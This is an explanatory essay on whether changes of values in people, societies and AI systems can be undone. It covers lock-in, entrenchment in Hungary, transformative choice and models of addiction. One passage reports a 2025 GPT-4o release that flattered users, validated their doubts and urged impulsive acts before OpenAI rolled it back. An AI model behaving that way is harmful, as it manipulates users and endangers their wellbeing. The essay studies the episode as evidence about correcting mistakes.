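# Irreversibility and Lock-in as a Test of Hazardous Value Change

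## Why it matters whether a change of values can be undone

The values of people, societies and AI systems sometimes change. They can reverse some of these changes in a day, others only after decades, and a few perhaps never. One way to judge a change of values before it happens is to estimate how likely a reversal would be if the change proved a mistake, and to treat a low estimate as a warning. The three cases below, one imagined and two real, differ widely in how likely a reversal would be.

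A man starts going to a betting shop on Fridays with people from work. At first he goes for the company and could stop without missing much. Two years later he goes for the betting, and most of his friends are people he met there. Nobody is stopping him from quitting, but when his sister begs him to, he finds he has no great wish to.

Hungary adopted a new constitution in 2011 under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. It emphasises Christianity, the Hungarian language and national traditions, according to *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost the April 2026 election, and in December the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, began work on a new constitution to replace it. He expects this to take at least a year, according to *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary*, a report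 by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. His government intends to hold a referendum but has not scheduled one.

In the AI case, OpenAI undid the change in less than a week. In April 2025 it released a retrained version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could undo the change without persuading the model to behave differently.

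### The basic terms

A value change is a lasting shift in what a person, a group or an AI system aims at or judges to be good. Passing moods and changes in factual belief do not count. For example, someone who gives up meat because she has come to care about animal suffering has changed her values, but if she gives it up because a doctor warned her about cholesterol, she has learned a fact. Whether language models have values in the sense that people do is disputed, but here an aim that shows in a model's behaviour is enough.

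Return means getting back to the earlier values, or at least to a position from which one could choose them again, within a stated time and with stated resources. Reversibility is the probability of return, and an estimate of it means little unless both conditions are specified. OpenAI could almost certainly return to the old GPT-4o within a week. A Hungarian in 2012 would have had to call the chance of another constitution within five years slim, because Orbán's party held a two-thirds majority in parliament.

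Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and a few years later her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. If the two had reigned in the opposite order, England might well have stayed Catholic. The term describes how an outcome came about, so even an outcome that depended entirely on the order of events can still be easy to change.

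Entrenchment is the use of rules or powers to make a decision harder to change than it was to make, as when a parliament passes a law by simple majority that only a two-thirds majority can repeal. People can also entrench a decision by choosing who holds office. András Baka, a former head of Hungary's supreme court whose term Viktor Orbán's Fidesz government cut short, says in the Czech newspaper report *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* (Lidovky.cz) that officials such as the president owed their appointments to a plan for keeping the old system alive after an election defeat. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the AI research group Forethought, listed Hungary among the countries whose leaders had succeeded in entrenching their power. Eight months later, Hungarian voters removed those leaders. Magyar's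 party, Tisza, won 141 of 199 seats, eight more than the two thirds it needs to amend the constitution, according to the Slovak report *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* (Topky.sk). With nine fewer seats, it would have governed under Orbán's constitution without the power to amend it alone.

The winners have since begun to entrench changes of their own. A June amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) from the Polish research institute OSW. Magyar also wants a constitution that not every new two-thirds majority can amend. Human Rights Watch likened another of his amendments, which removes Orbán-era officials, to Fidesz's methods.

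Hysteresis occurs when a change persists after its cause is gone, so that reversing it takes a larger push or another route. The word comes from the study of magnets. Iron magnetised by an electric current stays magnetised after the current is switched off, and demagnetising it takes a current in the opposite direction. Values can behave similarly, as when a public comes to accept censorship during a war and goes on accepting it in peacetime. Unlike entrenchment, which is usually deliberate, hysteresis can occur without anyone intending it.

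### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Lock-in is the strongest of these words and the hardest to define. The most careful attempt is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of how AI could make institutions permanent. It defines an important feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a given time if how the feature will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-negligible probability. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples.

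Suppose that ten moral outlooks each have a one-in-ten chance of guiding the world's governments a thousand years from now. Then a war ends, and two of the ten now share nearly all the probability. The war was a lock-in event on this definition, even though nobody can yet tell which of the two will prevail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take these probabilities to be the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations and still treated things like the weather as random. This makes the concept clear, but the probabilities are hard to measure because no such observer is available.

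Global value lock-in is a special case of lock-in in which powerful actors, who might previously have adopted any of many different values, all come to hold values from a much smaller subset. It is then very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that subset. The definition includes a lock-in that eventually ends, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the future is.

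Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of probability, in preference to an older definition by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The three researchers ask, in effect, for whom change would be almost impossible. Answering that requires settling which actors count and which options they have, which is difficult if some of those actors were designed to dislike certain changes.

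MacAskill also objects to the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that is impossible to leave. A society might stay the same indefinitely because the people in power keep choosing to shape it the same way, even though they could change it. He considers such cases central to the concept, and a definition based on impossibility excludes them. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. He accepts the 2023 definition of lock-in as the best available, and adds that under it lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. There is no sharp boundary between the two because the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

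The disagreement with Ord matters in practice because it means that listing the obstacles to going back is not enough to estimate reversibility. To go back, a person must notice the mistake, still want to return and be able to. The man in the betting shop faces hardly any obstacles, but his chance of going back may still be poor.

Irreversibility and lock-in can also occur separately. A society that forgot its old religion and then adopted new convictions every generation could not return to that religion, but its values could keep changing. A dictator who froze the values already in force would prevent future change without changing anyone's values, and someone who checked only whether recent changes were reversible would not detect this lock-in.

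### The argument for the test

The case for treating a low chance of return as a warning runs as follows.

1. People may be wrong about values, both the ones they hold and the ones they are about to take up.
2. People correct such errors if somebody still holds, or can recover, the values by which the error shows.
3. A change that removes this capacity makes any error it contains permanent.
4. So a change of values that removes the capacity carries a hazard that an otherwise similar but reversible change does not.

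Few people deny that they could be wrong about values in general, but those who are sure of the particular values at stake object that, if these values are right, leaving them open to revision is reckless because worse ones may replace them. MacAskill imagines someone who fears a future fascist regime arguing this way, and then observes that a fascist could reason in the same way about liberal democracy. Anyone can make this argument, whatever they believe, so it cannot by itself show that their values are right. The case for keeping values open to revision does not require deep scepticism, only a chance of error that is too large to ignore.

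The claim about correction is more contestable, but the GPT-4o episode is a small piece of evidence for it. Before the release, OpenAI's automated behaviour tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI could recognise the mistake afterwards because it still had a standard outside the model. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discourages this kind of flattery. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been one of the new training signals, and a company that judged the result by those ratings alone might well have counted the change as an improvement.

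Errors can also come to light in other ways, but not dependably. The new values may disappoint by their own standards, or later generations may work out the old ones again, which is a form of recovery and so is allowed for by the premise. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism was gone from Europe. Historians can still study what the Cathars believed, but no Cathars were left to object to what followed.

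Killing everyone who holds a value is the crudest way to remove the capacity for correction. MacAskill describes a subtler way, which would require better methods of altering one's own mind than anyone now has. A person might give himself a preference for obeying a favoured religious teacher, and also a preference for keeping that preference. If he later began to doubt the teacher, the second preference would give him a reason to suppress the doubt. He would then be unlikely to return to his earlier values, even if he had the means to do so.

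A change of values that is hard to undo is hazardous, but not necessarily bad. If the new values are better than the old, their permanence does no harm and may do good, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time. They also concede that their definition covers both a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess and the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind. Roughly, the expected damage from a change of values is the chance that it is a mistake, times the harm the mistake does each year, times the number of years it lasts. Reversibility affects how long the mistake lasts, but a change that is easy to reverse can still do harm in the meantime, as OpenAI recognised when it linked its flattering model to worries about users' mental health.

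### Why the estimate has to come early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard reason not to wait and see how a change of values works out before asking whether to reverse it, though he was writing about machines and industries. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). His example was the motor car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in the petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, other technologies had developed around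 the car and would have had to change with it. As a technology spreads, more companies and workers also gain a stake in it and resist control.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's two conditions for avoiding harm from a technology: people must know that it is harmful, and they must be able to change it. The same conditions apply to a change of values, but the first can be harder to meet. The effects of cars eventually became clear, since owning a car does not alter what someone means by clean air. A change of values can alter the standard by which people later judge it. If it does, the people in a position to act may never see the harm.

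Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict effects better. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. When such a decision is wrong, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and the harm it does is small and ends soon. He also believed that people can judge corrigibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will fare. His warning signs included long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which are visible at the start.

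Croy objects that this advice depends on prediction, which Collingridge had ruled out. Keeping a decision corrigible takes money and effort, and how much is worth spending depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes are. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The objection is sound, and it also applies to values. A low chance of reversing a change does not by itself determine how much a society should give up to keep reversal possible. Croy himself thinks prediction is possible to varying degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. While knowledge is scarce, he would have developers include at least some corrigible options among those they pursue.

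*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest statements suggest. Many new technologies carry familiar risks because they burn known fuels and emit known pollutants, and regulators have often caught up with them late. But the article counts catching up late as a success only if the environment does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. Correcting values late depends on a similar condition, and the early estimate is meant to show whether that condition holds.

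People can often estimate early how hard a change of values will be to undo, for much the same reason that regulators could foresee familiar risks. The ideals in a new constitution may be unfamiliar, and their effects on a people hard to foresee, but supermajority rules and loyal appointees are old devices that anyone can look for on the day the text comes into force. No Hungarian in 2011 could have said what fifteen years under the new constitution would do to the country's values, but anyone could already work out how many votes in parliament it would take to replace it.

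## Stating the change and what would count as going back

The first step of the test is to describe the change before it happens, in enough detail that people who disagree about it could later agree on whether anyone had reversed it. The description covers whose values would change, what they value now, what they would come to value, and what they would have come to value anyway. It also covers what would count as going back, by when, what burdens that would impose, and on whom. Until someone has defined going back, knowing how many votes it takes to replace a constitution is of little use, because replacing it may not change what people value. Hungary, for example, could soon have a new constitution and a public that thinks much as it did under the old one.

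An imaginary town votes to license its first casino. Most of the townspeople have always thought of gambling as a vice, and the worry is that they will come to see it as an ordinary evening out and a decent way to pay for schools. The change of values is this shift in what they approve of, not the change in the law, and part of it might have happened without the casino. Suppose that 70 per cent of them disapprove of gambling now, and that phone betting would have lowered the figure to 50 per cent in ten years anyway. With the casino, it falls to 40 per cent. The casino then accounts for ten of the thirty points, and undoing its effect means bringing disapproval back to 50 per cent, not 70.

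The cost of going back needs a limit because almost any change can be reversed at some cost. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit points out in *Opting*, a mid-1980s essay on life-changing decisions, that nobody can literally undo a deed, but people can apologise, compensate or retreat, and so return to something close enough to the old situation. She calls a decision a point of no return if going back is strictly impossible or prohibitively expensive. What counts as prohibitive depends on who pays. The council might easily afford to close the casino, but a croupier with a mortgage could not afford to lose the job.

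The choice of deadline can change whether the test gives a warning. For simplicity, let return mean that the townspeople close the casino. Its licence runs for ten years, and the council cannot afford to buy the owners out early, so the chance of return within two years is close to zero. Over thirty years, the licence comes up for renewal three times. If there is a one-in-four chance that voters refuse it each time, the chance that they refuse at least once is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. Someone who treats any chance below a half as a warning would therefore be alarmed if the deadline were two years but not if it were thirty.

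Both figures are correct. A longer deadline can never lower the chance of return, since a town that goes back within two years has also gone back within thirty, so anyone who wants a reassuring answer can get one by choosing a longer deadline. The deadline should depend on how long people can bear the harm. A man who loses his house to the casino in its third year gains nothing when it closes in its twentieth. The 58 per cent figure also depends on voters staying as willing to refuse as they were at the start. If they grow used to the casino, and the chance of refusal falls from 25 per cent to 15 and then to 5, the thirty-year figure is only about 39 per cent, which is low enough to bring back the warning.

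### Behaviour, judgement and disposition

Closing the casino would change what the townspeople do, but they might still think that gambling is fine. A return can therefore look complete at one level and be missing at another. The levels are behaviour, stated judgement (what people say is good when asked) and underlying disposition (what they would choose across many situations, including new ones). A former gambler has returned in behaviour and judgement but not in disposition if he has stopped betting and sincerely says he was right to stop, but would bet again within a week if a betting shop opened on his street.

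The levels can also differ at the start, so that a change looks deeper than it is. Ullmann-Margalit mentions Jews such as Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers. She observes that a formal change of religion like theirs need not involve any experience of conversion. An observer who recorded only the baptism would have counted a change of values where there may have been none.

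When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it restored the old model, along with whatever dispositions that model had. If the company had only instructed the new version to stop flattering people, the model might have stopped flattering them in its answers but kept the tendency to do so.

Behaviour is the easiest level to check, but disposition is the most informative because it determines whether a return will last. Whoever states the change should specify which level they mean and what evidence would settle the matter. For the town, the casino's takings would show behaviour, and an anonymous survey would show judgement. Disposition is harder to measure, but a later vote on a second casino would give some indication.

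### Noticing, wanting and being able

The chance of a deliberate return is the product of the chances that someone notices the mistake, still wants to go back and is able to:

P(return) = P(notice) × P(want, given notice) × P(able, given notice and want)

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who has two offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer for her local council. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows that people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and she expects that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. Suppose that this change would be a mistake, and that going back means caring about self-direction as much as she does today, in a job that allows it, within ten years and at a cost of no more than a year's pay.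 Suppose also, using invented probabilities, that she has a 0.8 chance of noticing the change, a 0.5 chance of wanting to go back if she notices, and a 0.4 chance of managing it if she wants to. Her chance of going back is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six.

Each figure after the first applies only if the earlier conditions hold. The 0.4 is Aneri's chance of getting out once she has noticed and wants to leave. That may well be higher than the chance for a police officer picked at random, since people who want to leave save money and retrain. Multiplying figures for police officers in general would therefore give the wrong answer.

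Removing practical obstacles can raise the chance of return only so far. If the council promised to keep a post open for Aneri, and this removed every practical obstacle, the last figure would rise to 1 and her chance of return to 0.4. It could go no higher without a change in what she notices or wants. Now suppose that the post is open but police training leaves only one officer in a hundred with any wish to go back. The product is then 0.8 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.008. The change is easy to undo in practice, but it is almost certainly permanent because almost nobody will want to undo it.

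Ullmann-Margalit's essay describes two kinds of life change that weaken different factors. A convert feels that he has no choice and comes to regard his old life as wrong or wicked, so he is unlikely to want it back. A drifter makes a series of small decisions without realising that together they amount to a big one. She cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who found that people can become locked into a career or a marriage without ever making a definite decision. A drifter has trouble noticing a mistake because there was no moment at which anything seemed to change. She contrasts both with people who "opt", knowing that they are making a momentous choice. They remember the life they turned down and may go on measuring their success against it, which should make a mistake easier to notice.

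The formula leaves out accidental returns, which might happen if the casino went bankrupt or a new generation found it dull. Also, the one who notices the change doesn't have to be the one whose values changed. With GPT-4o, OpenAI rather than the model noticed the change, wanted to reverse it and was able to. The statement should therefore specify whose noticing, wanting and ability the figures describe.

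### Who judges whether going back would be good

People need a standard to recognize a mistake, and after their values change they could use either their old standards or their new ones. Aneri may have made a mistake in joining the police by her present standards, but may have found her vocation by the standards she acquires there.

The best-known case for siding with the earlier self comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.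 In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

Ordinarily the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the recipient's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, but nothing clouds the nobleman's judgement. A promise also cannot rule out its own cancellation. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concludes that the wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, whom her husband has in a sense replaced. He finds this belief plausible, but admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins and that people could abuse the idea, as a bank robber would if he blamed that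 morning's robbery on his past self.

If the wife is right, the earlier self judges the change, and the later self's contentment does not justify it. This makes the test strict, but not every permanent change fails it, because an earlier self can be glad that there is no way back. Parfit imagines hypnosis that rids him of his laziness, his fear of flying and his addiction to nicotine, and he would welcome it. The nobleman's document secures only his behaviour. It gives the peasants his land but does not make him a socialist again.

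Letting the earlier self decide is a problem because the earlier self may be the one who is wrong. If the story were reversed, a young reactionary would tie up his estate to keep it from the peasants and become a socialist at fifty, and his wife would have the same reason to refuse him. Pettigrew gives a more everyday example, in which Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a theme park full of white-knuckle rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it then, so it seems foolish to let only his present tastes count.

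Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, treats neither the earlier nor the later self as the final judge of a big decision. Her example is a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Old Person, her name for the man before he became a father, did not want New Person's preferences, but New Person approved of having them. She responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who is asking it, who is answering, and on whose behalf. She calls a person's beliefs and desires his rationality base. What is rational for him to do depends on that base, and a big decision, "a gamble on one's future self" in her words, replaces it with another.

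If she is right, the test can estimate the chance of return but cannot determine whether return would be desirable, at least when the change goes deep enough. In the earlier essay, she suggests breaking such a decision into smaller steps. Someone offered a professorship in a country she has never visited might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and then decide. Each step is reversible. Drifters also take small steps, but the visiting professor is protected because she knows what hers are leading to and stops to ask whether she wants to go on.

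Ullmann-Margalit also argued that people cannot justify their most basic norms by reasons, just as a mathematician cannot prove axioms within the system built on them. Yemima Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, replies that nobody's convictions form such a system. She argues that people revise their norms much as scientists revise theories, when the norms lead to unforeseen results that they dislike. She grants that disliking a result is itself a value judgement. Still, if people do revise their norms this way, some of their values may survive a change and give both selves a common standard. Old Person and New Person might disagree about dullness but agree that neglecting the child would be wrong. It therefore helps to ask, before a change, which present values are likely to survive it, because the later self could still use those to recognise a mistake.

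L. A. Paul doubts that the earlier self knows enough to judge. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), all your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them, saying "I'd never go back, even if I could." You cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one, so you cannot weigh that life against your own. Your friends do know, but Paul distrusts their testimony because their preferences are now those of vampires. She thinks choices such as having a first child have a similar structure. She proposes choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. The earlier self still decides, but by how much it values discovery. In a review of the book, Krister Bykvist (2015) describes this value as holding whether the experience turns out good or bad.

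For the test, the vampires' enthusiasm is useful evidence that new vampires will not want to go back, but it is poor evidence that they were right to change. Pettigrew reports that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry in 2019 about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards one option. If a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because their values have changed.

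Paul's argument still allows people to estimate the chance of return. Someone who will never know what it is like to be a vampire can still count how many vampires go back. Paul accepts that people could base their decision on such impersonal facts, though she finds this unsatisfying when the life in question is their own. In her story, the offer also comes only once, so saying no is as final as saying yes. Anyone who refused because the change is irreversible would have to explain why refusing, which is also irreversible, is safer.

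Pettigrew would have Aneri value each option by a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to it, where a utility is a number measuring how much a self values an outcome. In his example, her past and present selves assign 2 to life as a police officer, and the future self who has lived it assigns 18. All her selves assign 6 to life as a conservation officer. If the future self has weight *w*, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which exceeds 6 when *w* is more than a quarter.

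With equal weights of a third each, police work wins by about 7.3 to 6. Pettigrew is wary of equal weights because, if the same numbers described a choice between fighting an oppressive society and learning to love it, equal weights would favor learning to love it. He therefore thinks it is often reasonable to give the present self more weight, and to give other selves less weight the further their relevant values are from the present ones. Another of his characters, Fernando, can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want the money for his children. Under Pettigrew's weighting, the retired Fernando's feelings cannot override his present ones simply by being stronger, because the more extreme they are, the less weight they get.

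Pettigrew also rejects the common argument "I'll be glad I did it". A reader choosing between a spy thriller and a romance may know he will be glad to have read whichever one he picks, so his gladness cannot show that he picked the right one. Regret is no more reliable. Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel, knows that writing it would raise her literary standards until her book no longer met them. She would then wish she had not written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. So neither a wish to go back nor the lack of one shows whether a change of values was a mistake.

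On Pettigrew's account, the values of both selves count in deciding whether return is desirable, and a drastic change isn't justified just because it makes people fervent. But the weights depend on who is choosing. He compares the present self to a chief executive who acts for the whole company and later hands over to a successor. Once Aneri has become a police officer, her new values are the present ones, and under the same rule she may give little weight to her earlier self, who wanted self-direction. Assessments made before and after the change could therefore differ even if everyone followed Pettigrew's rule correctly. The statement should record the weights, or at least whose values count, while the earlier self is still choosing.

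## How habit and addiction make a person's new preferences hard to reverse

Habit can change what people want without any argument or decision, so it partly determines whether a later self will want to go back. The man who began betting on Fridays for companionship became a little keener with each visit, without ever concluding that betting was good. This is preference capture, a change in preferences that sustains itself by strengthening the wish for what caused it. Addiction is the clearest example, and a useful one because researchers have counted how many addicts recover.

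### A threshold between two habits

The standard economic model of addiction comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They treat a habit as a stock. Every drink or bet adds to it, and a fixed fraction of it fades in each period:

dS/dt = c − δS

S is the stock, c is what the person consumes now, and δ is the rate at which the stock fades. A larger stock raises the desire to consume. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also leaves the person worse off, so the same drink satisfies him less than it once did.

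Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more of it later. In their model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × A > B

where σ is how heavily he discounts the future, A is how much a larger stock raises his desire for more, and B is how quickly each addition to the stock becomes more harmful than the last. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

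If the effect of past consumption is strong enough, the model has an unstable steady state, a level of consumption that a person could in principle maintain but from which any small departure grows. If he consumes slightly more, his consumption climbs to a high and stable level, and if he consumes slightly less, it falls, perhaps to nothing. This implies that few people will use small amounts of a very addictive good for long, and Becker and Murphy point out that most people either smoke heavily or hardly at all.

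A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how such a threshold works. It is not Becker and Murphy's derivation, because their consumers plan ahead and the gambler here follows a fixed rule. Let S be the strength of his habit. Each month it loses 20 per cent and gains the amount he bets, which is

c = 5S² / (S² + 100)

When S is small he bets very little, and as S grows his betting rises steeply and then levels off. The habit holds steady when the gain equals the loss, which means 5S²/(S² + 100) = 0.2S. One solution is S = 0. The others satisfy S² − 25S + 100 = 0, which gives S = 5 and S = 20.

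The threshold is a level of 5. If he starts at 4, he gains about 0.7 in the first month but loses 0.8, and the habit fades away. If he starts at 6, he gains 1.3 and loses 1.2, and the habit climbs towards 20. The climb is slow enough to miss, reaching about 8 after ten months and about 13 after twenty.

Suppose that he then tries to stop. While he stays away from the betting shop, the habit shrinks by a fifth each month. From 20, six months of abstinence leave it at 5.2, just above the threshold, so he relapses once he allows himself to bet again. Seven months leave it at 4.2, and the habit dies out on its own. The length of the break he needs depends on how far the habit has grown:

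| Strength of the habit when he stops | Months without betting he needs |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 13 | 5 |
| 20 | 7 |

He could also change his surroundings. The 5 in the formula for c stands for the pull of the setting, such as how near the shop is and how many of his friends go there. If moving lowers the 5 to 4.5, the threshold rises to about 6.1, and the six-month break that failed before now succeeds. If the figure falls below 4, the equation's only solution is zero, so the captured state disappears and his habit will fade even if he never tries to stop.

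Because of the same threshold, a temporary event can cause a lasting habit. Becker and Murphy's examples are a teenager pressured by his friends and a soldier under extraordinary stress in Vietnam. Either might take enough heroin to build up a large stock of past consumption, and still be addicted after the pressure or stress ends. The persistence of an effect after its cause is gone is called hysteresis.

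### What happened to the soldiers

The American sociologist Lee Robins interviewed soldiers who had returned from Vietnam about their drug use during and after the war. According to a review of her work, *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, 34 per cent of the soldiers had used heroin in Vietnam and 20 per cent had shown symptoms of dependence on it. In their first year back, 10 per cent of all the soldiers tried heroin but only 1 per cent became addicted again, or about one in twenty of those who had been dependent.

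Most of the veterans said they could easily have got heroin after their return, and many did take drugs again. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis*, a United Nations review of follow-up studies, reports that of 281 enlisted men who considered themselves addicted in Vietnam, 39 per cent said they had used no narcotics for three years after their return. The other 61 per cent presumably had used some, yet few of the veterans became addicted again. The illustration predicts this if the move home either lowered the pull of the setting enough to remove the captured state or raised the threshold above the habit the men brought back.

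Other explanations are possible, because the returning soldiers differed from most addicts in more than their surroundings. Most of the users in Vietnam took heroin less than daily, so their habits may have been mild. The United Nations review also describes 100 opioid addicts whom the psychiatrist George Vaillant followed after hospital treatment. Twenty years later, 40 per cent of them had been abstinent for at least three years. That is close to the soldiers' figure, but it took far longer to reach. Patients in such studies tended to have long arrest records and little work, and fewer of them than average were married, so place alone cannot explain the gap between the groups. Becker and Murphy, citing Robins, add that many veterans remained addicted and that others moved from drugs to alcohol. Whether a veteran who replaced heroin with alcohol has reversed the change depends on whether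 the change was defined only in terms of heroin.

### Most addictions end

A 2001–2002 survey of 43,093 American adults provides broader evidence than the Vietnam case, which may be peculiar to war. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues, 2011) uses the survey's diagnostic interviews to estimate how many dependent people eventually stop being dependent. Another paper from the same survey, quoted on the reference site Drug Policy Facts, estimates how many users become dependent.

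| Substance | Users who ever become dependent | Dependent people who eventually remit | Years until half have remitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 83.7% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 90.6% | 14 |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 99.2% | 5 |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 97.2% | 6 |

In *Addiction and Choice*, the psychologist Heyman (2013) uses these figures to dispute the view, held by many experts, that addiction is a chronic disease that compels people to take drugs. He points out that most people who become addicted to an illegal drug have quit by about the age of 30, usually without professional help. Only 16 per cent of those dependent at the time of the survey were in any kind of treatment, including self-help groups. People quit for the kinds of reasons behind other big decisions, such as money, fear of the law and the wish for their children's respect. Heyman argues that doctors came to see addiction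 as chronic because nearly all research until the mid-1970s was on patients in treatment, who were the least likely to quit.

Heyman also found that the share of remaining addicts who quit each year stayed about the same however long they had been addicted. If half of cocaine addicts quit within five years, that share is about 13 per cent a year. He infers that the brain changes drugs cause do not make quitting harder once someone is dependent. The finding counts against a stock of habit that grows for ever, but it fits one that grows and then levels off. In the illustration the habit levels off at 20, so a man who has spent ten years at that level needs the same seven months of abstinence as a man who has spent two.

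The survey probably makes return look somewhat easier than it is. Some people relapse after their interview. The survey also misses addicts who have died or are hard to find, although Heyman doubts that there are enough of them to change the picture. People in remission no longer meet the criteria for dependence, but they may still use the drug. And the lifetime figures are estimates of how many people eventually reach remission. In a Canadian survey, *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?*, 72 per cent of people who had ever been dependent on cannabis were in remission in the year before the interview. This is well below the American lifetime figure of 97 per cent, but the two are consistent, since some of the remaining 28 per cent may recover later. Only 53 per cent of the whole group were free of mental illness, suicidal thoughts and addictions of every kind that year, compared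 with 92 per cent of other people. Some of those problems may have come before the cannabis use, but remission evidently does not guarantee a return to good health.

Addiction is therefore reversible for most addicts, but the deadline matters, as it did with the casino. Dependent smokers are likely to recover within their lifetimes, but half take more than about 26 years, and by then many have seriously damaged their lungs. The first and last columns of the table together imply that roughly a third of nicotine users will at some time be dependent for that long. For cocaine users, the figure is below 1 per cent if Heyman's constant rate holds. By this measure, nicotine is much more likely than cocaine to trap the people who try it, though the measure leaves out cocaine's other effects.

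Some addicts quit in order to be better parents, which suggests that addiction can make return less likely without removing the wish to return. Heyman thinks that addicts keep this wish but act on a narrow view, in which the drug is the best choice for the next hour even though it is the worst choice for the next ten years and the people around them. He calls addiction ambivalent drug use. On this account, the old values survive alongside the new desire and can guide the person's choices again when a job, marriage or children make the longer view harder to ignore. Total capture, which would leave the person with no objection to the new desire, would be worse than ordinary addiction.

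### An experiment with phones

People who quit differ from people who do not, so surveys of who quit cannot show what habit contributed. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which participants to pay for cutting back. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, people in the paid group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use.

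While the payments lasted, the group used these apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a fall of 39 per cent. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. The reduction outlasted the payments, which is evidence of habit. But about two thirds of it disappeared within the first three weeks, so most people were drifting back to their old use.

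That result fits the illustration, in which a break that is too short ends in relapse, but it fits a habit with no threshold equally well. Allcott and colleagues use a model without a threshold, in which the stock fades at a steady rate and use can settle at only one level. To tell the two kinds of habit apart, an experimenter would have to vary the length of the break and see whether people who stopped for long enough stayed away for good.

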